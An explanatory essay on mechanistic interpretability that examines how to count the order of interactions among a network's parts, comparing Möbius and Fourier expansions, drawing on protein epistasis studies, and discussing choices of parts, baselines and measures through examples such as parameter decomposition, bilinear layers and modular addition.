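The main advantage of this expansion is that it divides up the variance, the average squared distance of the measure from its mean. If every part has an independent 50% chance of being intact, the variance of v is the sum of all the squared coefficients except b(∅)², so we can calculate the share that belongs to each order. This is a case of functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which Fumagalli and colleagues trace to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. They also point out that the division fails if the variables are not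 independent. A researcher who always ablates certain heads together therefore can't use it.

Replacing each 0-or-1 variable with (1 + σ)/2 converts the examples. The three-way AND becomes (1 + σ_A)(1 + σ_B)(1 + σ_C)/8, which expands into eight products, each with coefficient 1/8. The XOR becomes ½ + ½·σ_A·σ_B·σ_C.

| Example | Möbius effects by order | Fourier coefficients by order | Share of variance by order |
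|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (D and E) | First: 2.0, −1.4. Second: 0 | First: 1.0, −0.7. Second: 0 | All first |
| Three-way AND | First: 0. Second: 0. Third: 1 | 1/8 for every set | First 3/7, second 3/7, third 1/7 |
| OR of two backups | First: 1, 1. Second: −1 | First: 1/4, 1/4. Second: −1/4 | First 2/3, second 1/3 |
| Three-way XOR | First: 1 each. Second: −2 each. Third: 4 | First: 0. Second: 0. Third: 1/2 | All third |

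The two expansions agree on the sum but differ sharply on the AND. The AND is purely third-order in the Möbius expansion, but 6/7 of its variance in the Fourier expansion has order one or two, because ablating any one of the three parts lowers the average of the measure. The contrast is greater for longer ANDs. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, note that an AND of d parts is a single Möbius term but needs all 2^d Fourier coefficients. The reverse holds for XOR, where one Fourier product replaces seven Möbius effects.

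Both expansions are correct because they describe the same measurements exactly. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study the general problem that models with different coefficients can make identical predictions. They advise settling on a convention before interpreting any coefficient. Someone who reports that a network has "mostly pairwise interactions" therefore has to say which expansion they mean.

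The highest order is the same in both expansions. Replacing each variable by (1 + σ)/2 can create products of fewer parts but never of more, so the AND and the XOR have order three either way. This number is a poor count of terms because it is the same whether the highest-order effect is 0.001 or 100, and noise in real measurements will make nearly every coefficient differ from zero. For Möbius effects, the noise is also largest at high orders, where a spurious effect raises the count most. A Möbius effect of order k combines 2^k measurements, so its typical error is 2^(k/2) times that of a single measurement, or 32 times at order ten.

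### What geneticists learned from the same problem

Geneticists have argued about these choices for years, because the effect of one mutation often depends on which others are present, a dependence they call epistasis. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) shows that biochemists who compare mutants with one natural protein calculate Möbius effects, while those who average over all combinations of mutations calculate Fourier coefficients, up to a scaling factor.

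Averaging can hide how much a mutation's effect varies. In one of their examples, a mutation changes the binding energy of two molecules by +2.22 kilocalories per mole, but by −1.54 when a second mutation is present. The average over all backgrounds is −0.41, which describes neither case well, though it correctly suggests that we shouldn't expect the mutation to have the same effect in every background.

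Their other example is a potassium channel, a protein that lets potassium through a cell's membrane, with four mutations in all 16 combinations. The measure is the energy needed to open the channel. With the natural protein as the reference, the average size of the effects rises from 6.9 for single mutations to 7.9 for pairs, 11.1 for triples and 19.1 for all four. When Poelwijk and colleagues average over backgrounds instead, the first three figures fall to 2.0 or less, but the last stays at 19.1. They conclude that the four sites act as one cooperative unit.

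The 16 measurements they list imply that single mutations and pairs account for 76% of the variance, and the four-way interaction for 19%. These shares differ from what the averaged effects suggest because the averaged effect for four mutations is scaled to 16 times the Fourier coefficient b(S). A model with the best possible single and pairwise terms would have a typical error of about 1.3, but its error for the natural protein, the case people care about most, would be about 2.0. The four-way interaction is therefore not negligible in this real system, even though a model without it explains three quarters of the variance.

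A more recent dispute was about the same point. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 sets of protein data. Single and pairwise terms, plus a simple curve for the limited range of the measurements, explained a median of 96% of the variance and more than 92% in every set. They concluded that most proteins are far simpler than people had thought.

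*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) replied to an earlier version of that work. Dupic and colleagues had collected some of the data, and their own models had fitted it equally well, but they disputed the conclusion. In a simulation, they made the third-order effects as large in total as the first-order ones, and adding them to the model still increased the explained variance only slightly. In one of their antibody datasets, some fifth-order effects reached 0.5, with an error of around 0.005.

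Both sides seem right about their own question. For predicting a typical combination of mutations, 96% is very good, but the long interactions along a particular path from one protein to another may be decisive for what happens on that path. A sufficient decomposition is defined in terms of prediction, which favours the first approach, but only if the typical setting resembles the interventions people will actually make.

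### The error from leaving out long relations

A more useful question than "what is the highest order?" is how badly one predicts the behaviour without any interaction above order two. To answer it, a researcher chooses a set of ablations and describes how she drew them. She builds a model v₂ that contains only a constant, single effects and pairwise effects. She then calculates

E₂ = average over the chosen ablations of [v(S) − v₂(S)]²

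The square root of E₂ is a typical error in the units of the behaviour measure. Dividing E₂ by the variance of v and subtracting the result from 1 gives R², the share of variance the model explains. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses R² to judge models of interactions in language models, and estimates it from 1,000 random settings per input. Those models aren't limited to order two, but the calculation is the same.

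One way to build v₂ is to measure the Möbius effects of single parts and pairs and set all the others to zero. For the three-way AND, this predicts 0 everywhere, which is right in seven of the eight settings but wrong for the intact network, where the true value is 1. The typical error is 0.35. The other way is to fit the single and pairwise terms by least squares, choosing the values that make E₂ as small as possible. The fitted model predicts 0.875 for the intact network and either 0.125 or −0.125 for the other settings, so its typical error is 0.125.

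An advantage of fitting is that the predictions don't depend on the choice of expansion. Dupic and colleagues show that a least-squares model cut off at a given order makes the same predictions whether the variables are coded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1. The coefficients are less trustworthy than the predictions. In 0-or-1 coding, the model fitted to the AND gives every pair of parts a joint effect of +0.5, although a pair has no effect without the third part. Park and colleagues also found that fitted estimates of such effects are inaccurate unless the model includes all the effects that exist. It seems best to use the fitted model to measure the error and not to infer a mechanism from it.

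The choice of ablations affects the result far more than one might expect. If each part has the same independent chance of being intact, the variance for the three-way AND divides as follows.

| Chance that a part is intact | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.7% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 24.3% | 73.0% |

The mechanism is the same in all three rows. When most parts are intact, usually at most one of the three is missing, so the damage from each looks like a separate effect. When most parts are ablated, the measure is nearly always 0, and the rare exceptions need all three parts. Depending on how many parts are usually ablated, a researcher could correctly calculate that short relations explain almost everything or about a quarter. *Faith-Shap* (2022) makes this dependence explicit by defining interactions as the best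 fit under the weights the user gives to different settings.

So the set of ablations should match the interventions that the explanation is for. Someone who plans to remove a few parts from a working model should test mostly intact networks, while someone who claims that a small circuit works by itself should test networks that are mostly ablated. Reporting results from both kinds of test would be sensible.

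Some sets of ablations can't reveal long interactions, which is the same problem as with the sooty trees. If a researcher removes at most two parts at a time from the intact network, a model with single and pairwise terms will fit every result perfectly, whatever the network does when three parts are missing.

Random settings can fail too. A ten-way AND is active in only one of 1,024 equally likely settings, so a random sample of 1,000 would miss that setting 38% of the time. At the least, the test should include the intact network and report its error separately, as the potassium channel example suggests.

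The researcher still has to judge how much error to permit. If R² must be at least 0.85 over equally likely settings, a three-way AND passes as second-order with 0.86, while a five-way AND fails with 0.48. I would treat a failure as stronger evidence than a pass.

A large E₂ from a well-fitted model means that no account limited to single parts and pairs can fit those ablations much better, whereas a small E₂ means only that some such account fits them well.

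### How many settings the test needs

Measuring every effect is possible only in the smallest systems. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which makes 144 heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible settings. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the heads that matter for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. The times below assume that testing each setting on a whole batch of sentences takes one second.

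| Heads | Pairs | Time for all pairs | Triples | Time for all triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 10,296 | 2.9 hours | 487,344 | 5.6 days |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | 6.1 days | 178,433,024 | 5.7 years |

Heads are also fairly coarse parts. With features, which can number in the millions, even the pairs are out of reach.

The truncation test takes fewer measurements than these figures suggest, because it doesn't require measuring the triples. Fitting all the single and pairwise terms for 144 heads takes at least 10,441 settings, one for each coefficient. About a thousand new settings then give a reasonable estimate of the error from all the terms the model leaves out, whether they involve triples or groups of twenty. The new settings weren't used to fit the model, so the test also meets the main requirement in the definition of sufficiency.

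Researchers can reduce the computation further if most of the effects are zero. *Learning to Understand* (2024) shows that the Möbius transform becomes tractable when a function has few interactions and all of them are short, and later algorithms apply similar ideas to large models. A method that assumes short interactions will return short interactions, so its output is evidence for them only if those interactions also predict the results of new ablations well.

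A check that needs fewer measurements tests one pair of heads at a time. Martí-Gómez and McCandlish (2026), in *Inference of fitness landscapes with heterogeneous patterns of epistasis across sites*, derive how the variation in an interaction of order k across backgrounds depends on higher-order interactions. In a network, one could measure the joint effect of heads A and B repeatedly, each time ablating a random subset of the other heads. In the three-way AND, this effect is 1 when C is intact and 0 when it isn't, which shows that a third part is involved. Each background requires four settings of A and B, so testing ten important pairs in twenty backgrounds each would take 800 measurements.

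## Choosing the parts, the behaviour and the baseline

Every calculation in the previous section began with a list of parts, a number for the behaviour and a replacement value for each missing part. Researchers choose all three, and a different choice can shorten or lengthen a relation without any change to the network.

### The same computation in other coordinates

Suppose two neurons have activations x₁ and x₂, and the network's output is their product. Neither neuron has any effect while the other is at zero, so this is an interaction of order two. Now describe the same activations by their sum and their difference, u = x₁ + x₂ and w = x₁ − x₂. A little algebra gives

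x₁x₂ = (u² − w²)/4

The right-hand side is an effect of u alone plus an effect of w alone. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, the output is 15, u is 8 and w is −2. If a researcher ablates the neurons to zero, singly and together, she finds no single effects and a joint effect of 15. If she ablates u and w instead, she finds a single effect of 16 for u, because setting w to zero makes both neurons 4 and so the output is 16. She also finds a single effect of −1 for w and a joint effect of 15 − 16 + 1 + 0 = 0.

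Both descriptions are exact. Sums and differences of neurons are directions in the activations, as features are, so u and w are legitimate parts. Changing the parts can also introduce a joint effect. If a network computes u², that is a single effect of u, but in terms of neurons it is x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², where 2x₁x₂ is a joint effect.

Longer products come apart in the same way if one allows enough directions:

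x₁x₂x₃ = [(x₁+x₂+x₃)³ − (x₁+x₂−x₃)³ − (x₁−x₂+x₃)³ − (−x₁+x₂+x₃)³] / 24

Three neurons have become four directions with separate effects. But the first of the four sums always equals the other three added together, so no sum can change without at least one other changing. Ablating just one would correspond to a state that the neurons cannot be in. It seems reasonable to require parts that can be switched on and off separately, since the definition of v(S) assumes this.

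That requirement still permits the most trivial choice, treating the whole network as one part. The part is then either intact or at the baseline, so the only relation has two terms and explains nothing. Less extreme groupings are harder to notice. For example, if the researcher with the plural sentences had treated head A and neurons B as a single part, their joint effect of 3.4 would have counted as the effect of one part.

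### Neurons, heads and features

| Part | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The network's own nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | Small models have few enough to test in pairs | One behaviour may span several heads |
| Feature from a sparse autoencoder or similar tool | Often easy to name | The set of features depends on how many the researcher allows |
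| Parameter component | Consists of the network's own weights and can cross heads and layers | Costly to find, and so far mostly tried on small models |

The weakness of features in this table matters especially for counting terms. Researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, which is the set of features available to it. Enlarging the dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, an effect called feature splitting. Suppose a network raises some score only when a text is about law and in French. With one feature for law and one for French, this is a three-term relation. A larger dictionary might contain a feature for French legal texts, which reduces the relation to two terms. In the limit, the dictionary has one feature for every training example, and every relation has the form "this text, this output". A low count may therefore mean only that the dictionary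 is large.

### Dividing the weights

Features divide up the network's activations. Parameter decomposition divides up its weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components with three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights. (This is a different matter from the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns behaviour.)
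- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little machinery as possible, meaning few layers and matrices of low rank. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for a given input. A gradient gives the change in output for a very small change in a component. The method then runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts these until the output matches that of the original network. Further penalties push the components to add up to the original weights and to have low rank.

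They tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One represents 5 features in 2 dimensions and another represents 40 in 10, so each should have one component per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 (1 means the same direction), but had only 0.893 and 0.935 of the correct length. A third network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, using several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. The method recovered a component for each function, although some components also partly computed a second one.

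Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, wanted to avoid two weaknesses of this approach: gradients often predict the effects of ablation poorly, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many components an input needs. They begin with rank-one pieces and train a second, small network to predict each piece's importance for each input, from 0 to 1. During training they multiply every piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact and one with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training keeps the output close to the original under these random ablations and pushes the importances towards zero. On the two squeezed networks and two harder variants, the average cosine similarity was 1.000 and the lengths were between 0.992 and 1.031 times the correct ones.

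The two methods give different results for the network with 100 functions. Both find 100 components in the weights that lead into the neurons, one for each function. In the weights that lead out, the attribution-based method also finds 100, but the stochastic method finds one large component of rank 50 that every function uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier, attribution-based result came from a badly chosen setting, though they had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect. The explanatory relation has two terms under the attribution-based method, where a single component carries out each function, and three under the stochastic method, where each function needs both its own input component and the shared output component.

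### From toy networks to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the stochastic method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained with random ablations and also with ablations found by searching for the ones that did the most damage. The decomposition had room for 38,912 rank-one pieces but used only 9,972, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text.

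They require that one can remove any combination of the components an input does not need, not just all of them at once, without spoiling the output. This is meant to rule out a spurious decomposition much like the oversized dictionary. It would have one component for each training example, which produces the right output by itself, and one more component to make the total equal the network's weights. Every relation would then have two terms, but the decomposition would be a lookup table. It fails the requirement because some of the components that an example does not need will spoil the output if they are left in.

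This is a good defence against trivially low counts, but it applies only to the pieces that an input does not need. The 205 pieces that the input does need might interact in pairs or all at once, and the requirement favours neither. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how strongly pairs of pieces act on the same neurons at the same time. Most of the overlaps were small, which is encouraging, but the researchers call this work very preliminary. A measure for pairs also cannot detect a relation among five pieces.

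The network also only partly meets the requirement. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Either many small effects were adding up or some pieces mattered jointly, but we can't tell which from the totals.

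The same study gives a real example of how heads and weight components lead to different counts. One head in the model's second layer attends mainly to the preceding token, so researchers would ordinarily call it the previous-token head. Other heads in that layer do some of the same work. Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair of weight components that spans all six heads of the layer. One component helps to compute the queries and the other helps to compute the keys, which together determine where each head attends. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it. Explaining this attention in terms of heads therefore requires listing several of them, whereas explaining it in terms of weight components requires mainly one pair.

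They also compared their pieces with the features of transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what a block of neurons does. When the transcoders' dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. In one type of transcoder, 57.0% of the features in the small dictionary had more than one counterpart in the large one. The corresponding figure for the weight pieces was 2.7% after an eightfold increase in the number available.

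Transcoders were also less reliable under conditions they had not been trained for. Replacing every block of neurons with a transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder received the original network's activations, as it had in training. When the errors of earlier transcoders fed into later ones, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5. For the weight pieces, the increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 under either condition. The best transcoders did better than the weight pieces under training conditions, but a sufficient decomposition must by definition be accurate under new interventions, where the weight pieces did much better.

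### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Even when researchers agree on the kind of part, they may find many explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations one by one. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

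They first ran every sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. This gave 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per sub-network.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks for "the first input without the second" and "the second without the first", and accepts if either holds. The other checks for "at least one" and "not both", and accepts only if both hold. They looked for neurons that could represent these intermediate steps, and required every intervention on a step to have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. They found 159 ways to match steps to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

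Counting terms would not help anyone choose between the two algorithms. In both, each step combines two things into a third, so every relation has three terms.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The problem shrank when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four. Part of the result may therefore come from the small number of test cases, since XOR has only four combinations of inputs and a test with so few cases is easy to pass. A language model handles far more varied inputs. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in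 large models should show why.

They also point out that rival explanations may be harmless if the aim is to predict and control the network. Two decompositions can both be sufficient, as sufficiency is defined here. If they predict different effects for an intervention, a researcher can carry out the intervention and drop the decomposition that predicted wrongly.

The requirement that interventions match, which Méloux and colleagues used for the 159 placements, belongs to a general theory called causal abstraction. On this theory, a network implements an algorithm if some map links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable and changing the matching activations lead to the same output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, every network counts as implementing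 every algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations inside the network.

Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. They searched untrained language models, with random weights, for an algorithm that picks out a sentence's indirect object. With a sufficiently flexible map, the interventions matched the algorithm 100% of the time.

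A researcher with this much freedom can get any count she likes. For example, she can write down an algorithm with only three-term relations and train a map that finds it in the network. The complexity has then moved from the relations into the map. Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations. The proof does not apply under this restriction, but the restriction assumes that networks represent information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes do not. Even with linear maps, the count still depends on the choice of variables, since u and w are weighted sums of x₁ and x₂.

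A more hopeful result of theirs is that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. The complexity of the map may therefore carry information about what a network has learned, and anyone who reports a low count should also report how complex a map it required.

### Whether a network has one right set of parts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) see little reason to assume that a network has one true set of parts that a good enough method would find, though researchers often write as if it does. They call this assumption the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without regarding one of these levels as the real one. The firing of a brain cell is a simple step in one explanation and, in another, something to explain by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's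 membrane. So feature splitting may not be a defect, because broad and narrow features could serve different purposes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Bushnaq and colleagues have some sympathy with this, even though they designed their method to find a network's mechanisms. They suspect that a network may have a range of equally good sets of components, since training seems to work partly because so many good solutions exist.

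This pluralism fits well with a definition of sufficiency based on prediction. It also means that a count of terms describes a decomposition, so the number of terms a network needs is undefined until someone names the parts. But it does not resolve the problem raised by the XOR result. Pluralists usually argue that different explanations answer different questions or work at different levels, whereas Méloux and colleagues kept both the question and the level fixed and still found thousands of incompatible answers.

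Wimsatt's test of robustness, detecting the same thing by several independent means, might narrow the choice of parts. The simplest version repeats one method from different random starting points. In the language model, the directions that make up the weight pieces had an average best-match similarity of about 0.5 between runs, and whole pieces had only 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Transcoders would clearly be the best choice by this measure alone, but it is their features that multiply as the dictionary grows. Repeated runs also use the same method, so their agreement may be an artefact, as the mesosome was.

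Comparing different methods is better, although the methods now available are not very independent. The attribution-based and stochastic decompositions share authors and aim for the same three properties, so their agreement about the weights leading into the neurons is mild evidence. They disagreed about the weights leading out, which was more useful because it showed that either at least one method had gone wrong or the network has no single correct decomposition.

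Average attention patterns, ablations and the weights all indicate that the layer attends to recent tokens, so the previous-token behaviour is a robust finding about what the layer does. These lines of evidence differ on whether one head, several heads or a pair of weight pieces is responsible. At present, robustness seems workable for confirming that a mechanism exists, but much less so for determining which parts belong to it.

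It may be more practical to test whether the count is robust to the choice of parts. A researcher could fit a model of single and pairwise effects twice, once with heads as the parts and once with weight components. If both models predict new ablations well, her conclusion that short relations are enough does not depend on having found the right parts.

### Three baselines for one product

In the earlier example, two neurons have activations of 3 and 5, and the output is their product. Researchers usually set a neuron's baseline to zero, to its average activation, or to its activation on some other input, which they call resampling. We can take the averages over two other inputs, on which the first neuron has activations of 1 and 3 and the second has activations of 2 and 6. The averages are then 2 and 4.

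| Baseline | Neither intact | First intact | Second intact | Both intact | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Average (2 and 4) | 8 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Resampled (1 and 2) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Resampled (3 and 6) | 18 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

For baselines b₁ and b₂, the joint effect is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), which grows as the baselines move away from the neurons' normal activity. If the baselines are zero, the entire behaviour is a joint effect. If they are the neurons' average activities, the single effects are 4 and 2 and the joint effect is 1, which a researcher might well ignore.

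Zero is easy to use and has an obvious meaning, but a neuron whose activation is normally around 10 may never be at zero, and later layers may respond to that value in ways they otherwise would not. The average is closer to the neuron's usual values, but it can still be a value that no sentence produces, such as the average of a "singular" and a "plural" activation. Resampling uses only values that occur, though it can combine values that never occur together. It also brings in information from the other input, which can push the output towards a different answer. The results vary from draw to draw, as the last two rows show, so it takes many draws.

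The choice of baseline matters for real circuits too, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment on comparing years. Resampling is probably the best default for explaining behaviour on ordinary text, and a zero baseline makes more sense for someone who plans to delete the part.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that one advantage of working with weights is that they need not choose a baseline for activations, but this is true only in a limited sense. A rank-one piece computes a number from the input and multiplies one output direction by it. Removing the piece sets that number to zero, so zero is still the baseline, although training with partial ablations makes it less likely that the unneeded pieces depend on the exact value.

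### Scores, probabilities and inputs

A language model converts its scores for the next token, called logits, into probabilities. If only "are" and "is" are possible, the probability of "are" is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Suppose two parts each add 2 to d, whatever the other does. The two parts then have a joint effect on the probability but not on d.

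| Value of d without either part | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Joint effect on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

In the first row the parts look like backups for each other, and in the second they seem to cooperate. If a third part also adds 2 in the second case, a three-way effect of −0.28 appears. All of these effects come from the curve that turns scores into probabilities, just as the gains of Wimsatt's amplifiers multiply in volts and add in decibels.

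Differences between scores are usually the better measure for studying mechanisms, because the residual stream is a sum. Probabilities are more useful for finding out how often the model will give a certain answer. A researcher could also fit the additive effects and the curve together, as Park and colleagues did for proteins, but should restrict the curve in advance. A three-way AND is A + B + C with a cutoff at 2.5, so an unrestricted curve can make a third-order interaction look like a sum.

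The choice of inputs also matters. In the plural example, head D adds 2.0 to the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Suppose that with singular subjects it subtracts 2.0, because it favours the correct verb in both cases. Averaged over an equal mix of singular and plural sentences, D's effect is zero, so D drops out of the explanation. If the researcher examines the two kinds of sentence separately, she finds a three-term relation between D, the number of the subject and the score. If she instead measures the correct verb's score minus the wrong verb's, D adds 2.0 in every sentence and the relation has two terms again.

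The last measure is a sensible definition of getting the verb right, but it leaves how D distinguishes singular from plural to be explained elsewhere. She should calculate the prediction error for each sentence before averaging, so that opposite effects don't cancel out. She should also choose the measure, the sentences and the baseline before she looks at any counts, because with this many options, one will probably give a low number by chance.

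## Counting terms in a network's equations

A researcher who knows every weight in a network can look for joint effects in its equations as well as in experiments. A weighted sum has order one, because each input contributes separately, and a product of two different inputs has order two. The degree of a formula is the largest number of factors it multiplies together. The order can be lower than the degree but never higher. For example, x₁² has degree two but order one, because it involves only one input.

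### One operation at a time

An attention head begins with a score for each pair of positions in the text. The position that receives information supplies a query, and a position that might send information supplies a key. Both are weighted sums of activations, and the score is

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the lists of activations at the two positions and W is a fixed matrix. Multiplied out, the score is a sum of products, each with one activation from the query's position and one from the key's. Every relation has three terms.

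The head then converts its scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called the softmax:

weight(q, k) = e^score(q, k) / Σ_j e^score(q, j)

The sum runs over every position j the head can attend to, so each weight depends on all the scores. If one key scores 2 and the only other key scores 0, the first gets a weight of 0.88. Adding a third key that also scores 2 lowers the first key's weight to 0.47, even though the first key and the query haven't changed.

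Finally, the head multiplies each weight by a value, which is another weighted sum of activations at the sending position, and adds up the results. Even without the softmax, the output would be a product of a query, a key and a value. This relation has four terms, so a single attention head exceeds the criterion's limit.

An ordinary neuron is harder to classify. Many neurons apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. If the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is a three-way AND, and a neuron with a hundred inputs and a cutoff of 99 has an interaction of order 100. But ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1) never receives a negative total, so it is a plain sum. The order of interaction depends only on the numbers in these equations, since their form is the same.

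| Operation | What it combines | Terms, counting the output |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Each input separately | 2 |
| Attention score | One query activation and one key activation | 3 |
| Bilinear unit (a product of two weighted sums) | Two inputs | 3 |
| Attention output without the softmax | Query, key and value | 4 |
| Softmax over n positions | n scores | n + 1 |
| ReLU neuron with n inputs | Up to n inputs | Up to n + 1 |
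| Normalisation (division by the overall size of n activations) | n activations | n + 1 |

For the last three operations, the architecture gives only an upper bound on the number of terms, and it is too high to be of much use. Some researchers have therefore built networks that use only sums and products. Others keep the ordinary network and hold those operations constant.

### Layers that only multiply pairs

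Many current language models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through a non-linear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, left that function out. Each unit a of the resulting bilinear layer computes

g_a(x) = (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = Σ_ij w_ai v_aj x_i x_j

Their bilinear language models predicted text as well as ordinary ones after the same training time, but slightly less well after the same amount of data.

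The coefficients form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional table with one entry for each combination of an output and two inputs. The three indices correspond to the three terms of the relation, and the table completely describes the layer. It is also very large, since 512 inputs form 131,328 pairs for every output, including each input paired with itself.

To shorten the list, Pearce and colleagues choose one output direction, such as the score for the digit 5. This reduces the tensor to a symmetric matrix Q, which they split into eigenvectors:

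xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

Each eigenvector e_i is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue λ_i measures how strongly the pattern counts for or against the output. No products of different patterns remain. Rewriting x₁x₂ as (u² − w²)/4 is a special case, where the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two neurons. Any single output of a bilinear layer can therefore have three-term or two-term relations, depending on the coordinates. But different outputs usually have different eigenvectors, so coordinates that remove the joint effects for one output tend to leave them for another.

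The architecture fixes the number of terms, but how many eigenvectors matter has to be measured. In networks that classify handwritten digits, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit and were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks that classify pictures of clothes, the leading eigenvectors responded to edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

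In one task with a known answer, the network had to accept an image if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Only one eigenvalue was large, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. One pattern was enough because the similarity is squared, so a strong match and a strong mismatch both give a large positive number.

Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the eigenvectors could predict the network's behavior. Without running the network, they used the eigenvectors to construct faint masks that should make it mistake other digits for a 3. Adding these masks to images reduced accuracy much more than adding scrambled versions of the masks did.

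A small language model trained on children's stories has a feature that raises the scores of positive words such as "good" when the current word is a negation such as "not" and other features favour negative words. Neither condition is enough alone, so this is a real three-term relation. An approximation from two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activity, or 0.76 when the feature was active. This circuit was chosen because it was a good example, but across three language models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features when active. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to only 56% of the variance, so two eigenvectors can leave out a good deal even where the number of terms is certain.

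For deep networks, the method also needs to be given output directions, which usually come from sparse autoencoders. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes autoencoders whose features are quadratic functions of the activations. Versions trained under different assumptions learned different dictionaries but recovered stable subspaces of the input. A relation between two such features looks short, but each feature already combines pairs of activations.

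### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is the case that best suits the criterion. It works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 in place of 12. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

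The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which place it on a circle, and does the same for b. Here w is 2π/113 times a whole number, the frequency. The network scores each candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. At a frequency of 1, the number next to the correct answer would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore adds up waves of five frequencies, whose near misses fall on different candidates.

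Ordinary trigonometry expands the score into four products:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(wa)cos(wb)cos(wc) − sin(wa)sin(wb)cos(wc) + sin(wa)cos(wb)sin(wc) + cos(wa)sin(wb)sin(wc)

For a given candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers stored in the weights. Each product therefore relates one quantity computed from a, one computed from b, and the score, which makes three terms. Five frequencies give 20 such products, and Nanda and colleagues found 20 sizeable components when they broke the scores down into waves.

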